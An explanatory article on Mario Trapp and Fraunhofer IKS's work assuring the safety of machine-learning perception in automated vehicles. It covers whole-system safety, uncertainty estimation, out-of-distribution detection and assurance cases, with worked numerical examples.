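# Mario Trapp and Fraunhofer IKS on assuring the safety of machine-learning perception

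## Why Trapp would assure the whole system and not the network alone

Mario Trapp is a computer scientist who directs the Fraunhofer Institute for Cognitive Systems IKS, part of the German applied-research organisation Fraunhofer. He works in safety engineering, which means working out how a machine could hurt people and showing that it is unlikely enough to do so. He and his colleagues apply it to machines that perceive their surroundings through machine learning, such as automated cars and industrial robots. Trapp thinks that nobody can yet make the learned part of such a machine safe, and that engineers should therefore make the machine around it safe.

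Trapp came to the question from embedded systems, the software inside cars and other devices. According to his Fraunhofer IKS profile, *Prof. Dr.-Ing. habil. Mario Trapp*, he joined Fraunhofer IESE, a sister institute, in 2005, where he first ran a department for safety-critical software and then led the Embedded Systems division from 2009 to 2017. He became acting head of the Munich institute, then named Fraunhofer ESK, in January 2018 and its permanent head in May 2019. Since June 2022 he has also been a full professor at the Technical University of Munich (TUM). Fraunhofer IKS moved into a new building in Garching, outside Munich, in May 2026, and guests at the official opening on 13 October saw a demonstration of safe person detection (Fraunhofer IKS, 2026). Trapp himself makes the case for looking at the whole system, while much of the technical work is by his colleagues and partners.

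### Safety, risk and a missed pedestrian

An automated car may, for example, detect pedestrians using a camera behind the windscreen and a deep neural network, a many-layered model that has learned its behaviour from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. The network turns each image into outputs such as "pedestrian ahead", and the driving software brakes or steers accordingly. The part of the car that produces these outputs is its perception component.

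In *Why Safety Matters*, Trapp defines safety as freedom from unacceptable risk, and risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. Residual risk is what remains after engineers have applied all their measures. It must be below the level society accepts, which laws and standards are meant to capture.

These definitions concern harm, and a missed pedestrian is not yet harm. A rough breakdown, much cruder than anything an engineer would submit for approval, shows how much lies in between:

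expected harm per hour ≈ (pedestrians in the car's path per hour) × (probability that the network misses one) × (probability that nothing else prevents the collision, given the miss) × (severity of the collision)

The network determines only the probability of a miss. A lower speed makes a collision less severe and easier to avoid. A radar that brakes for any solid obstacle lowers the chance that a miss ends in a collision. Limiting the car's operating domain, the conditions it is designed for, to motorways reduces the number of pedestrians it meets, because hardly anyone walks there. So there are several ways to reduce the risk without changing the network. However, failures can coincide. Fog that hides a pedestrian from the camera may also hide her from a second optical sensor, making the backup weakest when the car needs it.

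### Nobody can specify a pedestrian in pixels

Classical safety engineering offers little help with the miss probability itself. In Fraunhofer IKS's *Safe Intelligence Magazine* for 2020/2021, Trapp explains that engineers using this approach assume they have specified the complete system, including all its configurations, interfaces and contexts of use. They analyse how the system could fail, define countermeasures and then produce the evidence that it is safe. Simon Burton, who directed the institute's safety research and was interviewed with Trapp, sums up the approach as asking what happens if something in the system breaks.

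This approach is sensible for a brake controller. Someone can specify how much pressure a given pedal travel must produce and how fast, and a tester can check the software against that specification.

The pedestrian detector has no such sentence. "Report every pedestrian" is clear enough to a human reader, but the software receives pixels, which may show a child half hidden by a parked van or a dark coat against a dark hedge. Engineers train a network on examples because they cannot write a rule that covers every case, and the number of examples is limited. The detector can therefore miss the child even when the chip works and the code runs exactly as written. Burton's question about broken parts does not cover this kind of failure. A white paper from fortiss, another Munich research institute, treats the same conflict between safety and the largely unpredictable behaviour of complex AI systems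 as the central problem of safe AI.

Better image recognition would still leave another gap. Trapp points out in the magazine that engineers cannot foresee every situation a car will meet, which other vehicles it will have to deal with, or what later software updates will change. Burton gives the example of a motorway pilot whose safety concept does not allow it to change lanes. The car has a problem as soon as the traffic control system closes its lane or the vehicles around it have to form a corridor for an ambulance. Trapp's chair at TUM says more bluntly that a static specification most likely rests on invalid assumptions about the system's context.

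### "Technically infeasible today"

Trapp therefore concludes in *Why Safety Matters* that "a concept like safe machine learning is technically infeasible today", and he organises his work around this conclusion. Engineers can instead try to assure the system despite the unsafe network inside it, which makes the task one for safety engineering more than for AI research. The article must date from 2021 at the latest, since the interviewer in the 2020/2021 magazine asks him to summarise it.

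Part of his reasoning is quantitative. He writes that people ask him how safety can be an issue when companies have driven automated cars for millions of miles. He replies that many orders of magnitude separate what an AI researcher would consider excellent from what a safety engineer could consider safe, and at one point he speaks of five to eight. He gives no calculation for that range, but suppose, for example, that a very good network misses one pedestrian in a thousand. An improvement of five orders of magnitude would mean missing one in a hundred million. To support that figure by testing alone, at the usual 95% confidence, engineers would need about 300 million independent encounters without a miss (with no failures in *n* trials, the upper bound on the failure rate is roughly 3/*n*). Millions of miles of driving, most of them with nobody in the road, would provide far fewer encounters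 than that.

Trapp's "today" refers to the state of the art around 2020. The field has changed since then, and his view may have changed too.

Trapp has mostly changed the emphasis. In *Resilience Revisited*, a set of conference slides from September of that year, Trapp (2025) sums up the position in a slogan, "not about Safe AI but about Safe Systems". The slides add a newer idea, that safety is a creative design task and more than the assurance of a finished product. They also apply the system view to the recognition task itself. One example splits a traffic sign into concepts such as a round shape, a red border and the digits, because limits of 20 km/h and 120 km/h differ by only one digit. Another pairs a learned detector for octagons with one from conventional computer vision. In 2020 Trapp wrote as if the unsafe network were a closed block with a safe system around it, but by 2025 he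 was looking for places inside the network where an engineer could put a check.

Trapp's statements from 2026 are less detailed. At the opening in Garching, he said the institute aimed to enable intelligent software and "safe artificial intelligence", which, read literally, is what he once called infeasible. But a ceremony with ministers rarely calls for technical distinctions, so the slides are a better guide to his views. *KI und Resilienz* (Trapp, 2026), an article in the German trade magazine Elektronikpraxis, starts from the familiar observation that AI often impresses and then fails in unexpected ways. According to an undated lecture announcement from McMaster University, he argues that complete specification and upfront guarantees are no longer enough. None of this suggests that he has changed his mind about where safety has to come from.

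Christian Agrell, who runs the AI research programme at the Norwegian assurance company DNV, reaches the same conclusion in a Digi.no opinion piece, *Vi må bygge systemer som tåler at KI feiler* (2026). He argues that society cannot wait for AI to become free of errors or fully predictable. If an autonomous ship misreads its surroundings and picks a course towards a collision, the rest of the system has to detect the error and intervene. Trapp goes further in the description of his TUM lecture course, *Engineering Resilient Cognitive Systems (CIT 4230005)*, where he says autonomous vehicles have failed to spread because safety assurance is missing, not because of machine learning. This is a sweeping claim, and a course description has no room to defend it.

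### How far proof can go

If testing cannot provide the numbers, formal verification might. It means proving that a program meets its specification for every permitted input, including those nobody has tested. Such a proof for the pedestrian detector would undercut Trapp's whole argument, because engineers could then assure the network directly.

Henne, Gansloser and colleagues judge such guarantees to be "almost impossible", even for constrained subproblems, in the institute's 2021 white paper, *Machine Learning Methods for Enhanced Reliable Perception of Autonomous Systems*. Their reason is that camera images and laser scans have very many dimensions, the networks have very many parameters, and a proof has to cover the combinations. For example, a colour image of 1920 by 1080 pixels, with 256 levels in each of three channels, can take 256^6,220,800 different values, a number with about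 15 million digits. Verification tools reason about whole sets of inputs at once, but these sets become hard to handle as they pass through layer after layer.

Henne and colleagues also raise a difficulty of another kind, which is that it is hard to prove that a network has learned the meaning of its task at all. This seems the more durable of the two objections, and it helps to look at what a verification tool typically proves. The standard property is local robustness. Given one image *x₀* and a small tolerance *ε*, the tool shows that

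*f(x) = f(x₀)* for every image *x* whose pixels each differ from those of *x₀* by at most *ε*.

In words, slight changes to this picture will not change the network's answer. This property is useful because changes too small for a human to notice can fool a network, but it falls far short of safety. It covers only images close to a single photograph. It also does not require the answer for *x₀* to be right, so a detector that reports "no pedestrian" for every image is perfectly robust by this definition.

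Assuring the car's safety requires a different theorem, which is that the network reports a pedestrian for every image within the operating domain that contains one. Proving this would require a definition of "contains a pedestrian" in terms of pixels, which nobody can write.

The half of the 2021 premise about size was a judgement about the tools of its time, which have since improved, so nobody should treat "almost impossible" as a permanent limit on the networks that tools can handle. The half about meaning, which is the one Trapp's argument needs, still holds because it does not depend on computing power. Even a much faster prover would need a specification to prove, and there is none for pedestrians in street scenes. Engineers can get further with narrower properties they can write down, for instance that the reported distance to an obstacle never jumps by more than a car could cover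 between two images. Such proofs would strengthen the case for a whole system, but they could not replace it.

### Four levels

In *We have to maintain a view of the overall safety concept*, an interview given soon after the institute took its present name, Hengl asked Trapp how to build a safe system around an unsafe part. Trapp answered with four levels of work, each needed because the one before it leaves something undone.

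The engineers first make the network itself as robust and explainable as they can. For the pedestrian detector, this means better training data and methods that estimate how likely a given output is to be wrong. Errors still remain, and Trapp says AI will always be more susceptible to them than conventional software. That "always" is a stronger claim than the "today" in his article, and he does not argue for it. The comparison is also slightly odd, because conventional software does not perform as well on perception tasks. Henne and colleagues note that the new methods beat many older ones by a large margin. Trapp's claim makes more sense if he means conventional software doing the kind of job it can do.

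He uses it that way at the next level, where a mechanism built on conventional principles checks the network's output and passes it on to the car's controls only if the check succeeds. This runtime monitor has to answer an easier question than the network does, because if simple software could tell whether a pedestrian is there, the network would be unnecessary. The monitor can establish that something solid stands within the braking distance without recognising a person, and that gives it something to check the network's output against. But it has to assume the worst about everything it cannot determine. The car would crawl past every bus stop in case a child ran out, and Trapp concedes that safety built on the worst case does not yield a product that anyone can sell at a reasonable cost.

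So the third level lets the system take account of where it is. As it drives, it monitors the situation, reassesses the risk and adapts its safety concept, so that it is cautious at the bus stop and quicker on an empty road. The institute's magazine gives an example from a factory. A static safety function stops the whole plant when somebody opens a protective door, whereas an adaptive one slows the machines nearby and lets the rest carry on. This does not guarantee that the system judges risk well, because engineers wrote the models it uses, and they could not foresee every situation either.

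Only experience can fill that gap, and the fourth level, which Trapp calls continuous safety management, organises how a company gathers it. The company brings the system into the field quickly, learns from the data, extends the scope in short update cycles and reacts fast when errors appear. His 2025 slides give a cycle time of 10 to 14 days for the automotive industry. However, the first pedestrian in an unforeseen situation meets a car that has not yet learned about it. In *Why Safety Matters*, Trapp therefore proposes starting with many restrictions on what the system may do and loosening them step by step, so that companies learn "without endangering anyone". That is fine as a goal but too strong as a prediction, because his own definitions allow for a residual risk that is never zero.

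### The car in the garage

Trapp wants the system to be available as well as safe, so the monitor alone is not enough. He told Hengl that a car parked in a garage tends to be safe, but it is not available, and nobody can depend on it to take them anywhere.

A pedestrian detector typically gives each candidate in the image a score between 0 and 1, and the car treats the candidate as a person if the score exceeds some threshold. Lowering the threshold means the network misses fewer people, but the car brakes for more shadows and litter bins. At a threshold of zero, the car would overlook no pedestrians, but it would brake for everything and couldn't go anywhere. This useless car would perfectly satisfy a requirement that mentioned only missed pedestrians, so engineers have to state what the car should achieve as well as what it must avoid. False alarms also become dangerous before the threshold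 reaches zero, because a car that brakes hard for a shadow risks being hit from behind.

Judging safety together with availability does not mean trading one for the other, at least not in Trapp's version. His definition of resilience, which Fraunhofer IKS's *The story of resilience, Part 1* quotes, is "optimizing utility whilst preserving safety in uncertain contexts". In the language of optimisation, utility is the quantity to maximise, and acceptable risk is a constraint on the solution:

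maximise utility, subject to residual risk ≤ acceptable risk.

Burton says much the same in the magazine when he asks for the best system performance that a tolerable residual risk allows. By this standard, engineers improve the car if they halve the detector's false alarms without adding any misses, even though it may be no safer for the people crossing in front of it. A smoother ride doesn't count as an improvement if achieving it raises the residual risk above the tolerable limit.

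## Estimating when a perception network is likely to be wrong

A car becomes more useful without becoming less safe if it slows down only when its pedestrian detector is likely to be wrong. To do this, it needs an uncertainty estimate, a number for each prediction that should reflect how likely that prediction is to be wrong. Most networks already produce a number that resembles an uncertainty estimate, but it is often a poor guide to whether the prediction is wrong.

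### Noise and ignorance

A detector can be wrong because the image is poor or because the network has learned too little. Engineers call the uncertainty that comes from a poor image aleatoric. At dusk, a distant person may cover a few dozen grainy pixels that could equally be a signpost, and further training cannot recover what the camera did not record. Henne and colleagues write in their 2021 white paper that this noise can vary between images, since fast motion blurs some frames but not others. A single error margin for the camera would therefore not be enough.

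Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in what the network has learned. If the training images contain nobody in a carnival costume, many different networks would fit those images equally well but give different outputs for a person wearing one. An engineer can reduce this uncertainty by adding images of people in costumes, but she cannot add every case, and she most needs a warning in the cases she forgets.

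### Why the raw score runs high

The number that most networks supply is the softmax score. The last layer produces a raw value *a* for each class, and the softmax function turns these values into positive numbers that add up to one:

*pᵢ* = exp(*aᵢ*) / Σⱼ exp(*aⱼ*)

If the raw values for "pedestrian", "cyclist" and "signpost" are 4, 1 and 0, the scores are 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%. The formula does not ensure that answers scored 93.6% are right 93.6% of the time, even though the scores look like probabilities.

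Training tends to push the scores up. Aravantinos and Schlicht, two researchers from the car industry, explain in *Making the Relationship between Uncertainty Estimation and Safety Less Uncertain* that the training examples give 100% to the correct class and nothing to the others, which rewards extreme scores. According to the white paper, the greater depth and size of modern networks have made the problem worse. The scores must also add up to one across the classes, so a network whose only classes are pedestrian, cyclist and signpost must classify a horse as one of them.

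Calibration is the match between stated confidence and observed accuracy. Suppose that a detector gives 1,000 answers. It attaches 95% confidence to 600 of them, of which 510 are right, or 85%. It attaches 60% to the other 400, of which 240 are right, exactly as stated. This detector is overconfident by ten points in the range where the car would rely on it most. The expected calibration error, a common summary, weights each gap by its share of the answers:

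0.6 × |0.85 − 0.95| + 0.4 × |0.60 − 0.60| = 0.06

Even perfect calibration would not be enough. A detector that is right on 90% of all images and reports 90% confidence for each one is perfectly calibrated, but its score never changes, so the car cannot use it to determine when to slow down. Calibration is also an average, so a confidence score that is accurate over a year of driving may be far too high at night.

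### Methods for a better estimate

Deuschel, Foltyn and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Uncertainty Quantification for Trustworthy AI*, a Fraunhofer overview, sort the available methods into data-based, architecture-modifying and post-hoc ones. Temperature scaling is post-hoc, because it leaves the trained network alone and divides the raw values by a constant *T* before the softmax:

*pᵢ* = exp(*aᵢ*/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*aⱼ*/*T*)

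Engineers choose *T* on images they kept out of training, so that confidence matches accuracy as closely as possible. With *T* = 2, the 93.6% from the example becomes 73.6%. The order of the classes stays the same, so the answer does not change, and scaling takes almost no computation. However, the fit holds only for images like those used to choose *T*, so a temperature fitted in sunshine may be wrong in fog. If the detector has a single pedestrian score, scaling also keeps all detections in the same order, so the scaled score separates right detections from wrong ones no better than the original.

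Monte Carlo dropout tries to get at epistemic uncertainty. Many networks train with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network at each step so that it does not come to depend on any one of them. Engineers normally turn dropout off after training. Here they leave it on, run the same image through the network *M* times and average the results:

*p̄*(*y* | *x*) = (1/*M*) Σₘ *p*(*y* | *x*, *θₘ*)

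In this formula *x* is the image, *y* a class and *θₘ* the set of weights left active in pass *m*. If the passes differ widely, the uncertainty is high. The amount of computation grows with *M*, which burdens a car's computer. The passes can also agree on a wrong answer because, as Aravantinos and Schlicht point out, all the samples come from the network whose reliability is in question. *The peril of popular deep learning uncertainty estimation methods* reports that Monte Carlo dropout failed to give high uncertainty on unfamiliar data, both in a two-dimensional toy problem and on real datasets.

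A deep ensemble uses the same averaging formula, but *θₘ* now stands for a separate network. Engineers train several networks of the same design on the same data, each from different random starting weights. If five networks look for pedestrians and score a figure beside a hedge at 0.95, 0.90, 0.20, 0.85 and 0.60, the average is 0.70. Five scores of exactly 0.70 would have the same average, but they would suggest a blurred picture that all the networks interpret alike, whereas the scattered scores suggest a gap in what the networks have learned. The engineer has to record the spread as well as the average to preserve this difference. The car has to store and run every network, and the method misleads when all the networks share a blind spot, which can easily happen when they are trained on the same images.

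Learned confidence avoids the repeated passes by giving the network an extra output *c* between 0 and 1. During training, the procedure mixes the correct answer *y* into the network's prediction *p*, using more of it the lower *c* is, and charges a penalty for low values of *c*:

*p′* = *c·p* + (1 − *c*)·*y*

loss = −log *p′*(correct class) − *λ* log *c*

If the network gives the correct class a probability of only 20% and *λ*, the weight of the penalty for help, is 0.5, the loss at *c* = 1 is 1.61. At *c* = 0.5, the mixed prediction for that class rises to 60%, and the loss falls to 0.86 even with the penalty. If the network had instead given the correct class 95%, the same drop in *c* would have raised the loss from 0.05 to 0.37. Training therefore favours a low *c* on images that the network tends to get wrong. In operation, the method needs a single pass through the network. But the scale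 of *c* depends on *λ*, so a *c* of 0.8 need not mean that the answer is right 80% of the time, and the procedure does not guarantee a low *c* for a new kind of object.

### The 2020 benchmark

In 2020, Henne, Schwaiger and two colleagues at the institute compared such methods by a standard closer to a safety engineer's than calibration is. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Deep Learning With Safety-Related Metrics* tested Monte Carlo dropout, deep ensembles, learned confidence and evidential deep learning against plain softmax. In evidential deep learning, the network outputs an amount of evidence for each class and needs only one pass. The datasets were MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes, such as automobiles, trucks and dogs) and the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (43 kinds of sign). The researchers trained a simple six-layer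 network and a deeper one, VGG16.

An answer counts as certain if its confidence lies above a threshold. The system uses certain answers and falls back on something safer for the rest. Two rates describe the result:

remaining error rate = certain but wrong answers / all images

remaining accuracy rate = certain and correct answers / all images

Both are percentages of all images, including the rejected ones. Subtracting their sum from 100% gives the share of images on which the system falls back.

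Deep ensembles gave the best trade-off on all three datasets. On MNIST, a suitable threshold cut the remaining error from 0.3% to less than 0.1% with little loss of remaining accuracy, although the authors caution that differences on this easy dataset often amount to a handful of images. On CIFAR-10, which was harder, a threshold could cut the remaining error from almost 12% to 2%, but this lowered the remaining accuracy from about 88% to 75%. The system then loses roughly 13 correct answers for every 10 wrong ones it removes, and it falls back on 23% of the images. The ensembles had seven members, but five did nearly as well. Monte Carlo dropout ran 100 passes, though 10 to 20 already gave good results.

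Learned confidence came a strong second on CIFAR-10, and on traffic signs it was close to Monte Carlo dropout and plain softmax. The paper plots its trade-off as a curve but gives no separate numbers for it. It often gave low confidence to correct answers, which is safe but makes the system fall back more often than necessary. The comparison also somewhat favours learned confidence, because the authors ran it on VGG16, where it worked considerably better, but used the small network for most of the other results. Evidential deep learning performed so badly on traffic signs that they left it out of those results, but they had solved the problem by their next benchmark.

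Plain softmax did better than the authors had expected, at least on the small network. On VGG16 it was much less well calibrated and much less useful for removing errors. Monte Carlo dropout also performed poorly on VGG16 because the outputs of its passes hardly differed. The authors suspect that the large network had learned so many redundant paths that switching some off made no difference.

The SafeAI workshop gave the paper one of its two best-paper awards for 2020. The two rates improve on accuracy alone, but they still count all errors equally. The paper opens with the danger of a confident network mistaking a pedestrian for a static object, yet its metric gives that error the same weight as confusing a cat with a dog.

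### What a threshold buys

The following figures are illustrative and use the paper's definitions. A network classifies 9,500 of 10,000 images correctly, and the engineers try two thresholds.

| Rule | Certain and correct | Certain but wrong | Fallback | Remaining accuracy | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 9,500 | 500 | 0 | 95% | 5% |
| Threshold | 9,000 | 60 | 940 | 90% | 0.6% |
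| Stricter threshold | 8,200 | 20 | 1,780 | 82% | 0.2% |

The moderate threshold gives up 500 correct answers to remove 440 wrong ones, which is worthwhile. Tightening it gives up another 800 correct answers to remove only 40 more wrong ones, or 20 for each error avoided, compared with about one before. Even the moderate threshold may be impractical, because a camera that takes 30 images a second would trigger the fallback almost three times a second if the uncertain images were evenly spread.

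Aravantinos and Schlicht object that papers on uncertainty routinely cite safety as their motive but seldom explain how uncertainty estimates make a system safer. They quote several that call such estimates essential for safety-critical systems without further explanation. They propose treating the estimate as a fault detector, much like the circuits that detect random hardware failures. A neural network is deterministic software, but nobody can predict how it will react when a pedestrian in the image moves slightly to one side, so in practice its failures resemble random ones. A fault detector is judged by the share of faults it catches, known in the automotive safety standard ISO 26262 as diagnostic coverage, so the exact meaning of a score such as "0.83" hardly matters.

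In the example, the moderate threshold catches 440 of 500 errors, a coverage of 88%, and the stricter one catches 96%. This fits neatly with the benchmark's metric:

remaining error = error rate × (1 − coverage) = 5% × 12% = 0.6%

A system that rejected everything would score well on coverage alone, so coverage should be reported with the remaining accuracy. Aravantinos and Schlicht would also want a separate figure for each kind of fault, because "pedestrian mistaken for a car" and "car mistaken for a pedestrian" have different consequences. The 60 errors left in the example could be 60 misread signposts or 60 overlooked people. Their objection is still relevant, because *Uncertainty Estimation for (High-Risk) AI Systems*, a Fraunhofer IKS page offering the institute's help to companies, acknowledges that many standards call for concrete approaches but describe them only in broad terms.

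### Inputs unlike the training data

The 2020 benchmark used test images of the same kind as the training images. An out-of-distribution input is of a different kind, such as a horse shown to a network that can only answer pedestrian, cyclist or signpost. None of those answers is right, so a good uncertainty estimate should be high for every such input.

*Is Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Learning Sufficient for Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Schwaiger, Sinhamahapatra and colleagues, 2020) tests whether existing uncertainty methods can detect unfamiliar images. The researchers trained three network designs on CIFAR-10, German traffic signs and a third image collection, then mixed in unfamiliar images, such as Belgian traffic signs for the network trained on German ones. Deep ensembles again did best, with evidential deep learning close behind. The methods caught some of the unfamiliar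 images with a reasonable loss of accuracy, but according to the white paper, none could reject a significant portion of them without greatly reducing overall performance. The researchers conclude that uncertainty estimates alone are not sufficient.

In *Know Your Limits*, Ulmer and Cinà offer a theoretical explanation for such failures in classifiers built from ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. Roughly, once an input is far enough from the training data, the network's raw values grow in proportion to the distance. Doubling the values 4, 1 and 0 from the earlier example to 8, 2 and 0 raises the top score from 93.6% to 99.7%, so the input farther from the training data gets the higher confidence. The explanation doesn't predict how often these failures will occur, because pixel values have a ceiling and real images are never infinitely far from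 the training data.

An alternative is to ignore the scores and use the network's internal representation of an image. The last layer before the output turns each image into a long list of numbers, a point in a space where similar images should lie close together. In *Is it all a cluster game?*, Sinhamahapatra, Koner and colleagues (2022) computed the centre of each cluster of training images and flagged a new image as unfamiliar if it lay far from all of them. With ten clusters on CIFAR-10 and a training method that pulls images of the same class together, about 90% of the images in a cluster belonged to one class. A single distance threshold for all clusters did slightly better in most cases than a separate threshold for each, even though the largest cluster had almost 2.5 times the radius of the smallest.

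The study's other results were also mixed. One combination of training method and distance measure worked best when CIFAR-10 was the familiar dataset and CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, was the unfamiliar one. Ordinary training with a different distance measure worked best when the datasets were swapped. The authors found "no clear winner", which is awkward for an engineer who has to choose a method before knowing what will appear on the road. All these are early results on small pictures with one label each, and the authors ask for tests on real automotive, medical and industrial images.

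### From labelled pictures to street scenes

A detector has to locate objects as well as identify them, so it can also be wrong about where they are. For a pedestrian at the kerb, half a metre can determine whether she is in the car's path. Fraunhofer's *Uncertainty Estimation in Object Detection* describes an experiment on KITTI, a set of driving scenes from Karlsruhe. The researchers trained one version of a detector to predict a variance for the position of each box it drew around an object. This variance was a better indicator of how well the box matched the real object than the ordinary confidence score.

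A pedestrian the detector misses entirely is a harder problem, because there is no prediction to attach an uncertainty to. Running several passes or networks might help, since one of them may detect her, but the engineer then has to decide how to merge their boxes. *Query2Uncertainty* (2026), which studies 3D detection under changed conditions, groups matching boxes in its Monte Carlo dropout and ensemble baselines and removes any box without a match. This is a reasonable way to suppress noise, but it would also delete the box for a pedestrian whom only one pass had detected.

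The merging rule also affects calibration. *GroupEnsemble* (2026) reports that its detections were underconfident when it used the average confidence of the merged boxes and slightly overconfident when it used the highest. For the figure beside the hedge, the average would be 0.70 and the highest 0.95.

An independent comparison from October 2025 raises doubts about whether adding special methods for estimating uncertainty is worthwhile. netidee's *Final Evaluation and Conclusion* (2025), the closing report of a scholarship project, compares four versions of the small detector YOLO11n: the plain detector, an ensemble, a form of Monte Carlo dropout and an evidential method. They were trained on street scenes in mostly clear weather and tested on four other datasets, including ones with artificial fog and rain. All four found objects about equally well. The plain detector, using one minus its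 confidence as the uncertainty estimate, did best on all four measures of uncertainty quality, and the evidential method came close. On an ordinary processor, the plain detector managed about 21 images a second, the evidential method 19, the ensemble 16 and Monte Carlo dropout fewer than 7.

Differences between the two studies could explain why this result seems to reverse the 2020 one. The ensemble in the netidee project duplicated only parts of the network, whereas Henne and colleagues used complete networks, and ensemble members that share parts are more likely to make the same mistakes. YOLO11n is also small, and Henne and colleagues had already found raw scores more trustworthy in a small network. In addition, the project's four measures depend on how well the scores rank right detections above wrong ones, so the plain detector could do best on all four and still be overconfident. Temperature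 scaling might then correct much of that overconfidence with very little extra computation. An engineer would be wise to test the plain score first and use an ensemble only if it improves the results enough to justify its computing time.

None of this covers objects the detector has never learned, which the institute's more recent work addresses separately. *Finding Dino* (Sinhamahapatra, Schwaiger and colleagues, 2024) presents PROWL, a method that needs no training on the scenes where engineers will use it. The engineers list the classes they expect, such as road, car and person, and supply a few examples of each. A large pretrained vision model turns each example into a numerical prototype. PROWL then compares every pixel of a new image with all the prototypes and marks it as unknown if even the best match is poor. A second model, CutLER, outlines whole objects without naming them, and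 PROWL labels an object unknown if most of its pixels are. It might therefore label the person in the carnival costume "unknown", which is enough for a car that has to avoid her.

Adding CutLER's outlines to PROWL reduced the share of ordinary pixels flagged by mistake from 26.6% to 1.75% on RoadAnomaly, which contains unusual objects and animals in road scenes. Maskomaly, a comparable method that does need labelled training scenes, wrongly flagged 11.9%. In railway scenes, the outlines raised the overlap between the flagged area and the true object from 8% to 83%, because PROWL alone had also flagged bushes and buildings that were missing from its list of six classes.

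These figures need some caution. False alarms are counted at the setting that finds 95% of the unknown pixels or, if a method never finds that many, at the most it can find, which may flatter that method. The benchmark withholds the answers for its 100 RoadAnomaly test images, so the scores appear to rest on the ten validation images. In the railway test, the researchers had painted the strange objects into the pictures themselves. PROWL did worst on RoadObstacle, where small objects lie on the road at various distances. The overlap there was only 49%, although detecting obstacles far ahead matters because the car would still have time to brake for them.

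## Building the assurance case and judging its evidence

Once engineers know how often the pedestrian detector misses someone, they still have to show that the car is safe enough to drive. They do this with an assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. They often draw it as a tree, with the main claim at the top, narrower claims supporting it, and test reports and other evidence supporting the narrowest claims. They record their assumptions in notes beside the tree.

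Two standards shape such a case for a car. ISO 26262 covers harm from malfunctions, such as a software bug or a broken chip. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe the harm would be, how often the situation arises and how well people could avoid the harm. Together the ratings give a level from A to D, which determines how rigorous the development must be. In an example from Trapp's 2025 slides, a cruise control that accelerates by itself gets level B on a motorway but level C when the car is stopping at a pedestrian crossing, so engineers have to work to level C.

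ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality", covers hazards that arise although nothing is broken, such as when a network overlooks a child while running exactly as programmed. It requires a numerical acceptance criterion for each hazard but lets the manufacturer choose the number.

### From the top claim to the network

Burton and Herd (2023), in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, express the top claim as a contract. As long as the conditions meet certain assumptions, the network's output has to meet certain guarantees. No realistic network manages this every time, so the claim concerns a probability:

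P(output meets the guarantees | conditions meet the assumptions) ≥ acceptance criterion

A much simplified case for the pedestrian detector might contain these parts:

| Part of the case | Example |
|---|---|
| Top claim | The risk of hitting a pedestrian whom the camera overlooked is acceptably low |
| Operating domain | City streets up to 50 km/h, in daylight, without fog |
| Acceptance criterion | No more than a stated number of such collisions per million miles |
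| Requirement on the network | Locate people within 40 metres to within 50 cm, missing no more than a stated share |
| Evidence | Test results, robustness checks, data analysis, trials of the runtime monitor |
| Assumptions | The lens is clean, and the radar catches a stated share of the network's misses |

The share of people the network is allowed to miss depends on the share the radar catches. If the radar catches fewer people than the engineers assumed, the top claim can fail even if every figure in the network's test report is correct.

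Engineers could require a remaining accuracy rate, as defined in the institute's 2020 benchmark, of for example 95%, with the remaining errors spread evenly over all scenarios. Without the even spread, a detector could have a good average while missing nearly everyone at dusk. Engineers would also need to limit the remaining error rate, because the other 5% includes people whom the network misses with high confidence.

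### Four kinds of evidence

*A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) sorts the evidence into four categories, each concerning a different part of the path from a cause, such as poor training data, to a dangerous failure.

Running the detector on test images and counting its misses gives a direct estimate of the failure rate. Such estimates are necessary but weak on their own, because a network can produce very different outputs for two similar images, and tests can cover only a tiny share of the scenes a car will encounter.

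Engineers therefore also test for known weaknesses. They add noise, blur or artificial rain to the images and check whether the detector still finds the people. A good result gives them some reason to believe the measured miss rate also holds for untested images.

The third category covers measures taken during development, such as making the training data cover the operating domain better. For example, engineers can plot each person's height in the image against how well the network outlined them. The network usually outlines tall figures well, so a group of tall figures that it outlines poorly is worth investigating. If they turn out to be cyclists, the engineers know to collect more images of cyclists.

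The fourth category consists of measures that work while the car is driving. A rain sensor can detect that the car has left its operating domain, and an out-of-distribution detector can reject an unfamiliar image. The engineers have to show how often such measures work, because a monitor that catches half the dangerous misses supports a much weaker claim than one that catches nearly all.

In practice, the categories depend on one another. If the artificial rain reveals a weakness, the engineers add rainy images, retrain the network and measure it again, then rely on the rain sensor for any weakness that remains. The tree records how these pieces fit together, but someone must still judge how much a good robustness test should count against a disappointing miss rate.

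### Putting a number on doubt

Burton and Herd look for doubt in the context the engineers have assumed, in the evidence itself, and in the inference from evidence to claim. For a pedestrian detector, doubt about the context is hard to remove. Nobody can fully define what counts as a pedestrian, so the engineers cannot be sure that their test images include every relevant kind, and repeating the test on similar images does not help. Burton and Herd suggest changing the requirement so that the car must detect every obstacle, human or not, or restricting where it may drive.

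Some doubt can be calculated. Herd and Burton (2024), in *Can you trust your ML metrics?*, use subjective logic, which divides an opinion about a claim into belief *b*, disbelief *d* and uncertainty *u*, adding up to one. After *r* successes and *s* failures, the values are:

*b* = *r*/(*r* + *s* + 2), *d* = *s*/(*r* + *s* + 2), *u* = 2/(*r* + *s* + 2)

With no data, *u* is 1. It shrinks as observations accumulate, whether they are good or bad.

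The paper's example is a network that recognises construction-site signs so that a motorway pilot can hand control back to the driver. The network found 470 of 480 signs, a recall of 98%. The formulas give a belief of 0.975, a disbelief of 0.021 and an uncertainty of 0.004. The paper recommends replacing the 98% with 95.6%, the lower end of a computed range for the true recall. It describes this range as a 95% interval, but for these counts a 95% interval starts at about 96.2% and a 99% interval at 95.6%, so the recommended figure is slightly more cautious than intended.

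They next ask how far to trust the measurement, given how well the network is calibrated. The belief that it is well calibrated is 0.995, and they multiply the earlier belief and disbelief by this number. Whatever is lost becomes uncertainty:

*b′* = 0.995 × 0.975 ≈ 0.97

*u′* = 1 − *b′* − *d′* ≈ 0.01

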